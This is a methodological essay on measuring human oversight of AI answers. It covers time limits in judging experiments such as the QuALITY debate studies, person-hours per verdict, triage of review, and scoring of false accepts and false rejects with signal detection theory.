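Reading speed and question difficulty vary so much that it helps if every judge works under every time budget and every question appears under every budget. Nobody can judge the same question twice, so the experimenter rotates the budgets across sets of questions. With six budgets, the questions are split into six sets. The first judge gets set A with the first budget, set B with the second, and so on. The second judge gets set A with the second budget, set B with the third, and so on, with the last set getting the first budget. After six judges, each set has appeared once with each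 budget.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) used a rotation of this kind, called a Latin square. Participants in a university lab decided whether documents were relevant to a search topic, such as black bear attacks or railway accidents. They had 15, 30 or 60 seconds for each document and saw either all of it or one paragraph that a program had selected. This gave six conditions of 20 documents each.

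The order of the time limits matters because people improve with practice. In a similar online task in Maddalena's *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, every worker judged two documents at 30 seconds, then two at 15, two at 7 and two at 3, so that they could get used to the task before the short limits. But an earlier experiment of his had shown that workers' first couple of judgments tended to be the worst, and in this design those all fell in the 30-second condition. Agreement with earlier, careful judgments was higher at 15 seconds than at 30. To check that practice was not responsible, he ran a further experiment in which each worker kept one limit throughout, and agreement was still higher at 15 seconds.

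An experiment needs more time budgets when more of the curve is in doubt. The formula has three unknowns, so three budgets are the minimum, but data from only three cannot show that the formula is wrong. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* used six, from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. Each participant had 60 trials at each budget, and all six budgets appeared equally often in every block of trials. The paper then fitted the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of the unknowns that make the observed answers most probable. Sixty trials per budget take minutes when a trial lasts a few seconds, but they would take days with budgets of up to ten minutes, so oversight researchers have to spread the trials over many judges.

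Some psychologists set a level of accuracy and find the time limit at which each person reaches it. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* describes an experiment that shortened a person's deadline whenever they got at least 15 of 16 trials right and lengthened it otherwise. This would work well for speed-readers, who would end up with less time. But the sessions would be long, because at five minutes per question, each adjustment would take 80 minutes.

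### Enforcing the limit on the screen

Parrish and colleagues let judges read the question and both options before starting the timer, and judges could not submit an answer until they had started it. That works when each option is one sentence. If the judge has to check a page of analysis or a block of code, reading the AI's answer is a large part of the work, so the answer should appear only after the timer starts.

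The timer stayed visible as judges scrolled. Hiding the limit would be a mistake. According to the theory that Karşılar and colleagues tested, people who are unsure when a deadline will fall should start lowering their standards earlier, so some of the lost accuracy would come from that uncertainty.

The material has to disappear when time runs out, or judges can keep reading. They then need a moment to click their answer. This grace period was 30 seconds in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study and 5 seconds for Pang and colleagues' hurried readers. Lim and colleagues limited only how long people could see an image and let them take as long as they wanted to choose a label. To stop people from studying the image from memory, the screen flashed ten meaningless pictures after it, each for a fiftieth of a second. No similar method will clear a paragraph from memory, so a long grace period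 for text gives judges extra thinking time. Thirty seconds adds a third to a 90-second budget and half to a 60-second one. A short grace period, equal for all budgets, distorts the time limits less.

Parrish and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the judge hadn't chosen before the grace period ran out. A judge guessing between two options would be right half the time, so counting blanks as wrong can push accuracy at the shortest budgets below 50%, which the formula doesn't allow. It is better to ask judges to guess, and to report how many still leave the answer blank.

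Experimenters can also either let judges submit early or make them wait. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* lists the usual ways of controlling speed in the laboratory, including deadlines, which set only the latest time for an answer, and response signals. With a response signal, the participant must wait for a tone and then answer almost at once. Experimenters typically discard answers that come too early or too late, so they know quite precisely how long each person had.

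Maddalena compared letting people answer early with making them wait, using documents. At 30 seconds, American workers who could answer early agreed with the careful judgments at a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.61 for those who had to wait. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. He concluded that making people wait was better. Among Indian workers, however, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, so the benefit may depend on who is judging.

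Making judges wait out the time limit gives a cleaner curve of accuracy against time, because everyone gets all of it, but it also irritates people. In Lim and colleagues' study, four of the ten participants who had to look at each dog for 2.5 seconds said this was too slow, and the researchers recommended letting workers answer early. A supervisor at work can stop whenever they feel sure, so a study meant to predict real checking times should let judges do the same and record when they stop.

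### Ninety seconds with a short story

Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study is a useful test of these rules because it included a careful main experiment at one time limit and pilots at several. Fourteen freelance writers who had read the stories wrote the arguments. No AI was involved, so advances in AI since 2022 don't directly affect the results.

The 194 judges had passed a reading test and worked under a 90-second limit in three conditions: the story alone, the story with quotations the writers had picked, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Each judge did all three conditions in a random, balanced order but never saw the same question twice. Judges earned a small flat fee and a larger bonus for each correct answer.

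QuALITY questions have three wrong options, and the researchers kept one. They chose it either because at least three of five hurried readers had picked it, or because most unhurried readers had named it the best decoy. In about half of the questions the same option met both tests. The paper gives accuracy separately for each case:

| What judges saw | Median time | Decoy met both tests | Hurried readers' choice only | Unhurried readers' choice only |
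|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 69 seconds | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 54 seconds | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The quotations made judges faster and more accurate. They probably shortened the search, which corresponds to a higher b or a smaller d in the curve.

Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate than the others. Those who did well when given only the story also tended to do well when given everything (a correlation of 0.43). Accuracy rose by about four points between a judge's first ten tasks and last ten.

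While the writers were still producing arguments, a separate group of 55 workers judged them under different time limits. In the first round, everyone had 60 seconds. Several people who had arguments to read felt rushed, so in the second round the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions. In the third round, the limit was 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 for the other half. Accuracy changed little, and the paper describes the change inconsistently. Its main text reports a slight drop from 90 to 120 seconds, while its appendix reports small increases with longer limits, most visible when judges had only the story.

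### Why doubling the time changed so little

QuALITY's unhurried readers did much better than its hurried ones, so time must matter, although the pilots, taken at face value, suggest that it hardly does.

One explanation is that 60 to 120 seconds covers too small a part of the curve of accuracy against time. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read about 5% of the story in one minute and 10% in two. If accuracy depended on how much of the story the judge had read, going from one minute to two would make little difference.

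But judges with only the story were already right about two thirds of the time at 90 seconds, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They were probably using the browser's search function. In one question about a spaceship, the wrong option mentions bounty hunters, and a judge who searches the story for the phrase can find in seconds that it never appears. Accuracy on such a task may rise quickly as judges search, stay nearly level once searching stops helping, and rise again only when they have time to read properly. Someone who fitted the formula to data from one to two minutes would find a ceiling of around 70% and wrongly conclude that more time would not help.

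The judges may also have stopped early, as the median judge in the main experiment did. A limit of 90 seconds or 120 makes no difference to a judge who would answer after 57. Parrish and colleagues thought it possible that workers had rushed as much at 120 seconds as at 60. Making judges wait for the full time or comparing the times they used under each limit would test this.

The changes between rounds weaken the evidence further. No round included both the 60-second and 120-second limits, so comparing them mixes the effect of extra time with that of practice. Practice should have made the later, longer limits look better, so it cannot explain a flat result. But the writers were also improving, because they saw how judges had responded to their arguments, and they earned a larger bonus for misleading a judge than for convincing one of the right answer. Better deceptive arguments could have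 cancelled out the benefit of more time, which would fit the appendix's remark that the gain was clearest for judges who saw no arguments.

Early stopping and the narrow range together seem enough to explain the result. The pilots show that choosing a limit of one minute or two makes little difference for this task, but they provide very little evidence about limits of five or twenty minutes.

### Five minutes and a second round of arguments

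In the single-turn study, neither side could reply. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added counter-arguments from ten professional writers and set the time limit more systematically.

The researchers began with a pilot of 32 freelance judges, who first read the arguments and quotations without a time limit or access to the story. The judges then read the counter-arguments, and finally could open the story for up to five minutes. The researchers kept the 16 judges who did best with the story. Three quarters of these judges' first judgments took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of their final judgments, made with the story, took at most 195 seconds. The two figures add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

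Setting the limit this way is sensible because it gives judges time to read the arguments. The limit also rarely forces anyone to stop, so the handicap comes mainly from judges' unwillingness to read the whole story.

In the main experiment judges could abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure of the answer, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. These are the results after the counter-arguments:

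| What judges saw | Better to abstain if less than | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations and both rounds of arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and both rounds of arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Leaving out abstentions, neither the arguments nor the second round nor the change in bonuses made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

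Combining the two studies into a curve, with one point at 90 seconds and another at five minutes, would not isolate the effect of the time limit, because the judges also differed. The five-minute judges were the better half of a group that the researchers had already selected from 144 applicants, whereas the 90-second judges were crowdworkers who had passed a short test. If the judges who abstained under the first bonus scheme had guessed, those with the story and quotations would have been right about 79% of the time, compared with about 73% in the single-turn study. Better judges might account for the whole six-point difference.

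The follow-up also suggests why the curve has a ceiling. The researchers read a sample of questions closely and found that some had one clearly true answer and one false one. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a case could be made for both options. More time would help with the factual questions, but two people who had both read the story twice might still disagree on the interpretive ones.

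### Dog breeds and search results

Lim and colleagues' experiment shows how accuracy changes with viewing time when the limits cover the range that matters. They randomly assigned 30 people to see dog photographs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Everyone first studied 500 labelled pictures of ten breeds and had to identify the breed in at least 27 of 30 test pictures without a time limit. Each person then labelled 250 new pictures.

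After the researchers merged two terrier breeds that participants kept confusing, average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. Accuracy had leveled off by 1 second, but this may take many minutes with text, because a person sees a whole photograph at once and has to read or search a story.

Accuracy was slightly lower at 2.5 seconds than at 1 second. Lim and colleagues suggest boredom, but with ten people in each group, the difference may be due to chance. The average also hides differences between pictures. When the dog was small in the frame, accuracy was 69% at 0.1 seconds and 95% at 1 second, so a limit that is long enough for most items can be much too short for difficult ones.

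Judging whether a document matches a search topic is harder than recognising a dog but easier than understanding a story. Maddalena collected three judgments per document at each of ten viewing times from 6 to 50 seconds. Agreement with the careful judgments rose until about 30 seconds, then levelled off or dipped. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), the published paper on these experiments, put the best range at 25 to 30 seconds and reported that limiting the time improved quality.

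The exact position of the peak is uncertain because scores vary so much between neighbouring time limits. In a version of the experiment that paired shorter viewing times with more votes per document, the American workers' agreement score was 0.54 at 25 seconds, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5. The formula can't represent a peak, because it assumes accuracy never falls as time increases. This is another reason to plot the raw averages. If very long time limits do make judges less accurate, the likely cause is wandering attention, and an experimenter would want to know about it.

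Rahbariasl found that limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds made little difference to quality, though the shorter ones sped people up. This fits the early-stopping explanation, because Maddalena's workers took a median of about 13 seconds without a limit, so a cap of 30 or 60 seconds would not have affected most of them. Rahbariasl's judges who saw only the selected paragraph were faster than those who saw the whole document, and did as well or, in most cases, better. This resembles the effect of quotations in the single-turn study.

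Curves of accuracy against time seem to be rare for people who check AI answers. Bowman and colleagues and both Parrish studies used a single time limit in their main timed experiments, and the 2025 study that assigned limits at random used photographs of dogs. An experimenter who wants to know how accuracy in checking a current AI system's answers changes between two and twenty minutes will probably have to measure it.

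### Questions that hurried readers failed

Researchers often select hard questions by keeping the ones that hurried readers got wrong, as with QuALITY's HARD subset and Khan and colleagues' stricter filter. Selecting questions this way can make the effect of extra time look much larger than it is.

Suppose 1,000 questions are equally hard, and hurried readers have a 60% chance of getting each one right. Five people answer each question, and the researcher labels a question hard if most of them got it wrong. By chance alone, about 317 questions will be labeled hard, and the five readers will have scored 34% on those. Five new readers with the same time limit would score 60% on them. If the researcher uses 34% as the accuracy under the short time limit, then gives new readers three minutes and sees them score 65%, the researcher will report a gain of 31 points, although the extra time raised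 accuracy by only five.

Real questions do differ in difficulty, so the distortion is usually smaller than this. The remedy is to use one group of people to choose the questions and a new group to measure every point on the curve, including the shortest time limit. The filter also changes which questions the curve describes. Hurried readers fail some questions because the decisive passage is hard to find and others because the gold label is debatable, and extra time helps only with the first kind. Filtered questions therefore probably have a lower accuracy ceiling than unfiltered ones, so it is worth running some unfiltered questions as well.

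In the single-turn study, judges with 90 seconds and only the story were right 70.2% of the time on questions where only hurried readers had favoured the decoy, and 62.5% where only unhurried readers had. This is puzzling, because one would expect hurried judges to struggle most with decoys that had fooled other hurried readers. Parrish and colleagues suggested that more time and fewer options had made searching easier, but said they had no compelling explanation. Luck in the original selection could be part of it, since a decoy that three of five people happened to choose may not be especially tempting to the next three. Decoys that fooled unhurried readers are also probably close to the truth, so a quick search will not rule them out.

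## Counting the person-hours behind a verdict

An accuracy-time curve shows how long one judge may spend on one judgment, but a verdict usually takes much more human time. The judge reads the question before the clock starts, several people may judge the same answer, researchers discard some careless work, and experts may spend hours deciding what the right answer is. A study with a five-minute limit can easily use 25 minutes of human time per verdict, or an hour.

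*Person-hours per verdict* counts all of that time and divides it over the verdicts it served.

### The ledger

Suppose researchers test 200 questions under three conditions, for a total of 600 verdicts. Three judges vote on each verdict, and each takes the full five minutes. These figures are invented.

| Line | Assumption | Minutes per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 30 seconds for each judge | 1.5 |
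| Timed access to the material | 5 minutes each | 15.0 |
| Grace period | 30 seconds each | 1.5 |
| Catch trials (easy items with a known answer, to show whether a judge is trying) | 1 item in 10 | 2.0 |
| Discarded work | 1 judgment in 10 | 2.2 |
| Adjudication (another person settles a doubtful vote) | 1 verdict in 5, 10 minutes each | 2.0 |
| Marginal cost | | 24.2 |
| Training and qualification | 40 hours in total | 4.0 |
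| Gold labels | 3 experts, 30 minutes each per question | 30.0 |
| Full cost | | 58.2 |

The marginal cost is the time that one more verdict would take once the study is running. The full cost adds a share of the work that researchers do once, however many verdicts follow. In symbols:

marginal time = n × t / ((1 − c) × (1 − w)) + a × A

full time = marginal time + F / N

- n is the number of judgments per verdict, and t is the average time for one judgment, from opening the question to submitting the answer.
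- c is the share of catch trials among the items, and w is the share of judgments that researchers discard.
- a is the share of verdicts that go to adjudication, and A is the time each of those takes.
- F is all the one-off time, and N is the number of verdicts it serves.

A company deciding whether to check another 10,000 answers needs the marginal figure, and someone budgeting for an experiment needs the full one. The gold labels belong on a separate line because they measure the quality of the verdicts but don't help produce them. A supervisor in deployment usually has no gold labels, although a careful one would still pay experts to audit a sample. In the example, each gold label is used for three verdicts, one per condition, which adds 30 minutes per verdict. A fourth condition would reduce that to 22.5 minutes.

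A count of person-hours can easily omit the time of human debaters, the time judges who question an AI spend waiting for its replies, and the unpaid work of crowdworkers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI output, includes waiting in its assisted working times, along with prompting, monitoring, review and correction. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, analysed logs of 3.8 million tasks and found that people spent time searching for tasks, working on tasks they never submitted, and doing work that requesters rejected. None of that time would appear in a researcher's records.

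### What QuALITY's verdicts cost

Pang and colleagues published enough detail about QuALITY to account for most of the person-hours behind its verdicts. According to workers' survey responses, a timed task of ten questions took 11 to 12 minutes, or about 70 seconds a question, although the limit was 45 seconds. The extra 25 seconds went on untimed work, such as reading the question and its four options. Five people answered each question, so a timed verdict took about 6 person-minutes.

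The researchers wrote one question in every ten as a catch trial. Dividing the time among only the other nine raises the figure to about 6.4 minutes.

In the untimed check, a worker took 50 to 60 minutes on one text and its 20 questions, or 2.5 to 3 minutes per question. Three workers checked each text in the training set, so each verdict took 7.5 to 9 person-minutes. Five checked each text in the development and test sets, so each verdict there took 12.5 to 15 person-minutes.

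Three people who had read the whole story spent a combined total of only 2 or 3 minutes more per verdict than five who had skimmed it, mainly because one reading served 20 questions. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word text takes 20 minutes to read, or one minute per question. Each reader spent about 35 more minutes answering, or 1.75 minutes per question. That time included three rating questions after each answer, such as how much of the text the question required. If those ratings took half of the 35 minutes, an untimed judgment without them would take less than two minutes, including reading, and a verdict from three readers would take no more total time than one from five skimmers.

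The saving disappears when a text has fewer questions. With k questions per text, an untimed judgment takes about 20/k + 1.75 minutes:

| Questions per text | One untimed judgment | Three untimed judgments | Five timed judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.75 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 5.75 minutes | 17 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 | 21.75 minutes | 65 minutes | 6 minutes |

The bottom row often applies to people who check AI output, because each answer tends to come with its own documents. An experimenter who copies QuALITY's layout will greatly underestimate how long careful review takes these people. The bottom row usually applies to hidden-information designs too, because each judge gets only one question per story.

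The full cost of the dataset can be estimated from the number of texts. There were 381, each with two writers and 20 questions.

| Job | Times done | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing ten questions about a text | 762 | about 50 | 635 |
| Timed check of ten questions | about 4,230 | 11 to 12 | about 810 |
| Untimed check of one text | 1,605 | 50 to 60 | about 1,470 |

That is roughly 2,900 hours. The researchers kept 6,737 questions, so each one took about 26 minutes of human time.

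The total leaves out the 148 people who took a paid qualification test, of whom 45 passed, and the work the researchers had to replace. They removed 11 workers for low accuracy during the untimed checks. Whenever a worker fell below 75% accuracy in a round, they discarded all of that person's work from the round and paid someone else to redo it. They also reposted any text on which a worker had disagreed with the question writers at least 40% of the time.

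QuALITY's published cost is $9.10 per question. Pay for the three jobs in the table accounts for about $7.90, and the rest presumably covers replacement work, the qualification test and platform fees. Later researchers who used the dataset got its gold labels free, which is part of its appeal.

### Four ways to measure time

QuALITY's times, in minutes, are workers' own estimates. Researchers can also use the time budget, an on-screen timer, or a log of active time.

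| Measure | Too high when | Too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Judges answer early | Judges read the question or choose an answer off the clock |
| Screen timer, from accepting a task to submitting it | Judges take breaks or hold several tasks open at once | Judges prepare before accepting, or look for the next task |
| Active time, with idle periods removed | Judges leave the page open and do something else near the keyboard | Judges read or think without touching the mouse, or look things up in another tab |
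| Self-report | Judges have a reason to exaggerate, or count their breaks | Judges forget preparation and small interruptions |

Overlapping tasks make working time harder to measure. Hara and colleagues found that 61% of workers sometimes held two or more tasks at once, often to stop other people from taking them. Using the same logs, the researchers calculated a median hourly wage of $2.54 when they counted from acceptance to submission for each task, $3.18 when they counted overlapping time once, and $1.77 when they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work.

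In *TurkScanner*, Saito, Chiang and colleagues (2019) used a browser extension to time workers' tasks in three ways: from accepting the task to submitting it, while the task's tab was in front, and on a timer that workers started and stopped themselves. After each task, workers chose the measure they thought most accurate or typed their own figure. They picked accept-to-submit for 50% of tasks, their own timer for 33%, the tab measure for 10%, and a typed figure for 7%. The researchers had expected workers to choose their own timer most often, but workers almost never paused it, so it usually gave nearly the same time as accept-to-submit.

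Measuring active time requires a rule about what counts as idle. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individual people rate AI responses, removed pauses longer than 30 seconds and measured about 57 seconds per judgment. That cutoff is reasonable for a short chat response, but for a page of financial analysis it would delete much of the checking time, because a person can read for several minutes without touching anything. When people in the study also recorded an explanation after each judgment, the total rose to about six minutes per item.

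Self-reported times can be unreliable because workers gain nothing by reporting accurately, as *Boomerang* (2019), a paper describing a design for a crowdsourcing site, points out. Its design used each worker's reported times to predict the hourly pay that worker would earn on other tasks, so anyone who misreported would get misleading predictions.

When people report their time also matters. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks done by 16 developers. The developers recorded how long each task took, and by those records AI made them 19% slower. After the study, they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. Both figures came from the developers' own reports, so an experimenter should ask about each task as it ends rather than rely on a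 general impression. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, which gives a much finer record but takes a lot of labelling time.

Elapsed time also differs from person-hours. He et al. found that code changes written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than the same developers' other changes. That figure includes time the changes spent in a queue, so reviewers may have spent no more time on them.

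Person-hours have to be calculated from the mean or total task time. In Saito and colleagues' data, the median task took 148 seconds, but the mean was 278 because a few tasks took very long. Multiplying the median by the number of tasks would miss almost half of the hours.

### How long experts take

Experts checking professional work need far longer than crowdworkers checking reading questions. In OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, reviewing a deliverable took an expert 109 minutes on average, or 27% of the 404 minutes it took to produce one.

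Monitoring software recorded the review time, while experts estimated the working time and other experts checked their estimates. The same paper also gives a mean working time of 9.5 hours for these 220 tasks, compared with 404 minutes (6.7 hours). Using the longer time would put review at 19% of working time.

The 109 minutes would also overstate the time one expert needs to check one AI answer, because the experts compared at least two deliverables and had to justify their ranking in detail. But it covers only one expert, and the researchers had three people grade each deliverable. At 109 minutes each, a three-person verdict would take 327 minutes, or 81% of the time needed to do the task.

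Shorter answers take less time to check. In *ExpertQA* (2023), people with formal training and at least three years' work in a field spent 13.8 minutes on each question and AI answer. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute recording of a voice assistant on eight qualities. If three raters each scored the same 100 recordings a week, they would need about 35 hours in total. The paper calls this a directional internal estimate, and it excludes the time needed to train the raters.

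Some claims about time saved leave out checking. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) had experts sort 150 interview transcripts into categories, which took each expert 7.5 hours. Requesting the same work from an AI took 25 minutes of clicking, a saving of 94%. The calculation omits verification on the grounds that human and AI coding both need it, but adding equal time to both sides lowers the percentage saved. If verification took one minute per transcript, the totals would be 10 hours for an expert and just under 3 hours with the AI, a saving of 71%.

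### Hours and money

Two methods can rank differently by hours than by money. If one method needs 60 minutes from crowdworkers at $16 an hour and another needs 20 minutes from an expert at $150 an hour, the expert's verdict takes a third of the time but costs about three times as much.

Pay is a poor guide to expertise, however. *ExpertQA* paid its specialists, who came from 26 countries, $15 an hour, QuALITY paid its untimed readers about $16, and Becker and colleagues paid their developers $150. The GDPval researchers used median American wages to value the 109 minutes of review at $86, or about $47 an hour, but noted that experts as experienced as theirs would probably cost more. Costs reported only in dollars partly reflect where the judges live.

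Reporting hours alone treats an hour of a specialist's time as equal to anyone else's, even when only a few hundred people could do the job. It is best to report hours and pay separately for each kind of person, so that readers can apply their own wages.

### Costs after the verdict

When a judge turns an answer down, someone has to fix it or start again. The GDPval researchers included this in a simple calculation. An expert asks the AI for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task unaided if it isn't good enough:

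expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the AI's working time, R the review time, H the time an expert needs to do the task, and w the share of AI deliverables that experts rated better than a human's (a different w from the one in the ledger). For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025, w was 39%, so M + R + (1 − w)H is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, against 404 without AI. The AI worked 90 times faster than an expert, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the process was slower than an expert working alone.

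Assuming that every losing deliverable needs a complete redo is harsh. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated the speedup with repairs taking anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and got a range of 1.12 to 3.56. Even at the top of that range, the speedup is limited by the 109 minutes of review, which no repair can shorten. Other evidence in *GDPval* suggests a figure in between. When experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If only the bad and catastrophic ones needed a redo, the process would be about 2.2 times faster.

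An answer that a judge wrongly approves can take up more person-hours, because someone else finds the mistake later. Lijo proposes reporting the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with an undetected error. If AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only when an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. He applied this to an earlier experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those with the AI and some training in using it finished in 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but 60% of them reached the right answer instead of 84.5%. The break-even defect cost was about 47 minutes, which is not much time to undo a wrong recommendation to a client.

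The same calculation guards against mistaking overtrust for efficiency in oversight experiments, since judges who trust the AI too much also spend less time checking.

### Checking only part of the output

Supervisors can also save hours by triage, inspecting some outputs and letting the rest through. The average time per output is then the marginal time per verdict multiplied by the share of outputs that people inspect, plus the average repair time per output.

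Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated that share for document work in finance. He tested four AI models in three setups on six kinds of task, such as extracting the terms of an investment fund and reconciling account balances. A reviewer would inspect the AI's least confident outputs first and stop at a threshold chosen to leave errors in at most 1% of all outputs.

| What the AI had to do | Accuracy | Share to review, threshold chosen in hindsight | Share to review, threshold chosen beforehand | Cases within the 1% limit |
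|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just the task | 96.2% | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cite sources and state its confidence | 94.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, then check and correct its own work | 94.8% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

The most useful lesson for an experimenter is that choosing the threshold after seeing the errors understates the checking time a real reviewer would need. Ahuja avoided this by setting the threshold on half of the cases and testing it on the other half. But people would have to check every case in the first half, so that time belongs in the one-off person-hours.

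The 100% in the first row depends on the rule that reviewers may sort outputs only by stated confidence. In Ahuja's data, all three setups extracted fund terms without error, while reconciliation was right only about 80% of the time. A reviewer who knew that could skip most of the extraction checks even if the AI never stated its confidence.

He also concluded that only the self-checking setup failed to keep errors within the limit. The counts hardly support that, because it failed in four cases and the setup without self-checking failed in three. Failures also make triage appear to need less human work, since a reviewer who inspects too little reports a smaller share reviewed. That may be why the self-checking setup needed less review when the threshold was chosen beforehand than when it was chosen with hindsight.

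The shares still have to be converted into hours. No people reviewed anything in the study, so the calculation assumes that a reviewer corrects every error they inspect, however fast they work. The documents for four of the six tasks were synthetic and tidier than real ones. Ahuja also found that he had been marking two models down for correct answers because one of his answer keys was wrong, which is a reason to allow time for rechecking the keys.

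Accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that companies report the human oversight an AI system uses alongside its reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites that paper's result for two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

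Checking false alarms also takes time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of caseworkers checking food-assistance payments in the United States, assumed that each AI warning took five minutes to check, whether or not it was right. Varying this time between 2.5 and 10 minutes changed the cost but not which errors people could correct. With a real accuracy-time curve, varying the time would change both.

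Skipping review requires evidence that the error rate is low enough, and collecting that evidence takes hours too. Lijo gives the standard rule that about 3/q checked outputs with no errors are needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 outputs. At the invented ledger's 24 minutes per verdict, a supervisor would need 120 hours of checking before skipping any review, and would have to start again after a single error.

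## Scoring verdicts: false accepts and false rejects

A two-by-two table shows how the false-accept and false-reject rates are calculated. In a hypothetical experiment, judges check 1,000 answers, of which 400 are right.

| | Judges accept | Judges reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Answer is wrong | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each error rate comes from one row. The judges rejected 80 of the 400 right answers, a false-reject rate of 20%, and accepted 180 of the 600 wrong ones, a false-accept rate of 30%. In the "accept" column, 320 of the 500 answers were right, or 64%. People who use the answers care most about the 64%, but it depends on how often the AI is right as well as on the judges.

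Papers use different names for these errors. In some, detecting a wrong answer is the positive result, so a "false alarm" is a right answer that the judge rejected. In others, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the judge accepted. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which convention each one follows.

The judges' accuracy is 74%, and judges who behave very differently could match it:

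| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 (10%) | 200 (50%) | 74% | 77% |
| Middle | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) | 74% | 64% |
| Lenient | 240 (40%) | 20 (5%) | 74% | 61% |

The middle judge makes 120 more false accepts and 120 fewer false rejects than the strict judge, so both make the same total number of mistakes.

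### How many answers were wrong to begin with

If the false-accept rate rose from 30% to 50% and the false-reject rate stayed at 20%, the judges would approve 300 wrong answers along with the 320 right ones. About 52% of the accepted answers would then be right. The quality of the AI's work matters even more:

| Right answers per 1,000 | Accepted answers that are right, at 30% false accepts | At 50% false accepts |
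|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 15% |
| 400 | 64% | 52% |
| 900 | 96% | 94% |
| 990 | 99.6% | 99.4% |

In the last row, 99% of the answers were right before checking. Judges with a 30% false-accept rate reject 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 198 of the 990 right ones.

A study should report both error rates and the share of wrong answers in its test set, so that readers can redo the calculation for their own AI system. The calculation assumes that judges keep the same error rates when wrong answers become rarer, which the visual search experiments described below give good reason to doubt.

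### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily the judge accepts answers. It assumes that each answer seems right to the judge to some degree. Right answers seem more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts every answer that seems convincing enough to pass a threshold.

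*Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(1 − false-reject rate) − z(false-accept rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.3) is −0.52. *Bias*, usually written c, describes where the judge draws the line:

c = −½ × [z(1 − false-reject rate) + z(false-accept rate)]

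A c of 0 means the judge leans neither way, and a negative c means the judge accepts readily. (Papers that count a caught error as the positive result get the same d′ but the opposite sign for c.)

The strict, middle and lenient judges have d′ values of about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9. The lenient judge is the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones but accepts too many answers in a set where most are wrong. With the same d′ and a stricter threshold for accepting answers, this judge could reach about 83% accuracy.

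One current use of d′ is planning for the failure of automated checks. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation whose staff check work with an automated checker. In one illustration, the staff catch 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, and reject 5% of good work either way. That gives a d′ of 3.0 with the checker and 1.6 without. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real reviewers.

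In the same illustration, if staff without the checker set a stricter threshold and rejected 20% of good work instead of 5%, they would catch 78.9% of errors with no gain in skill.

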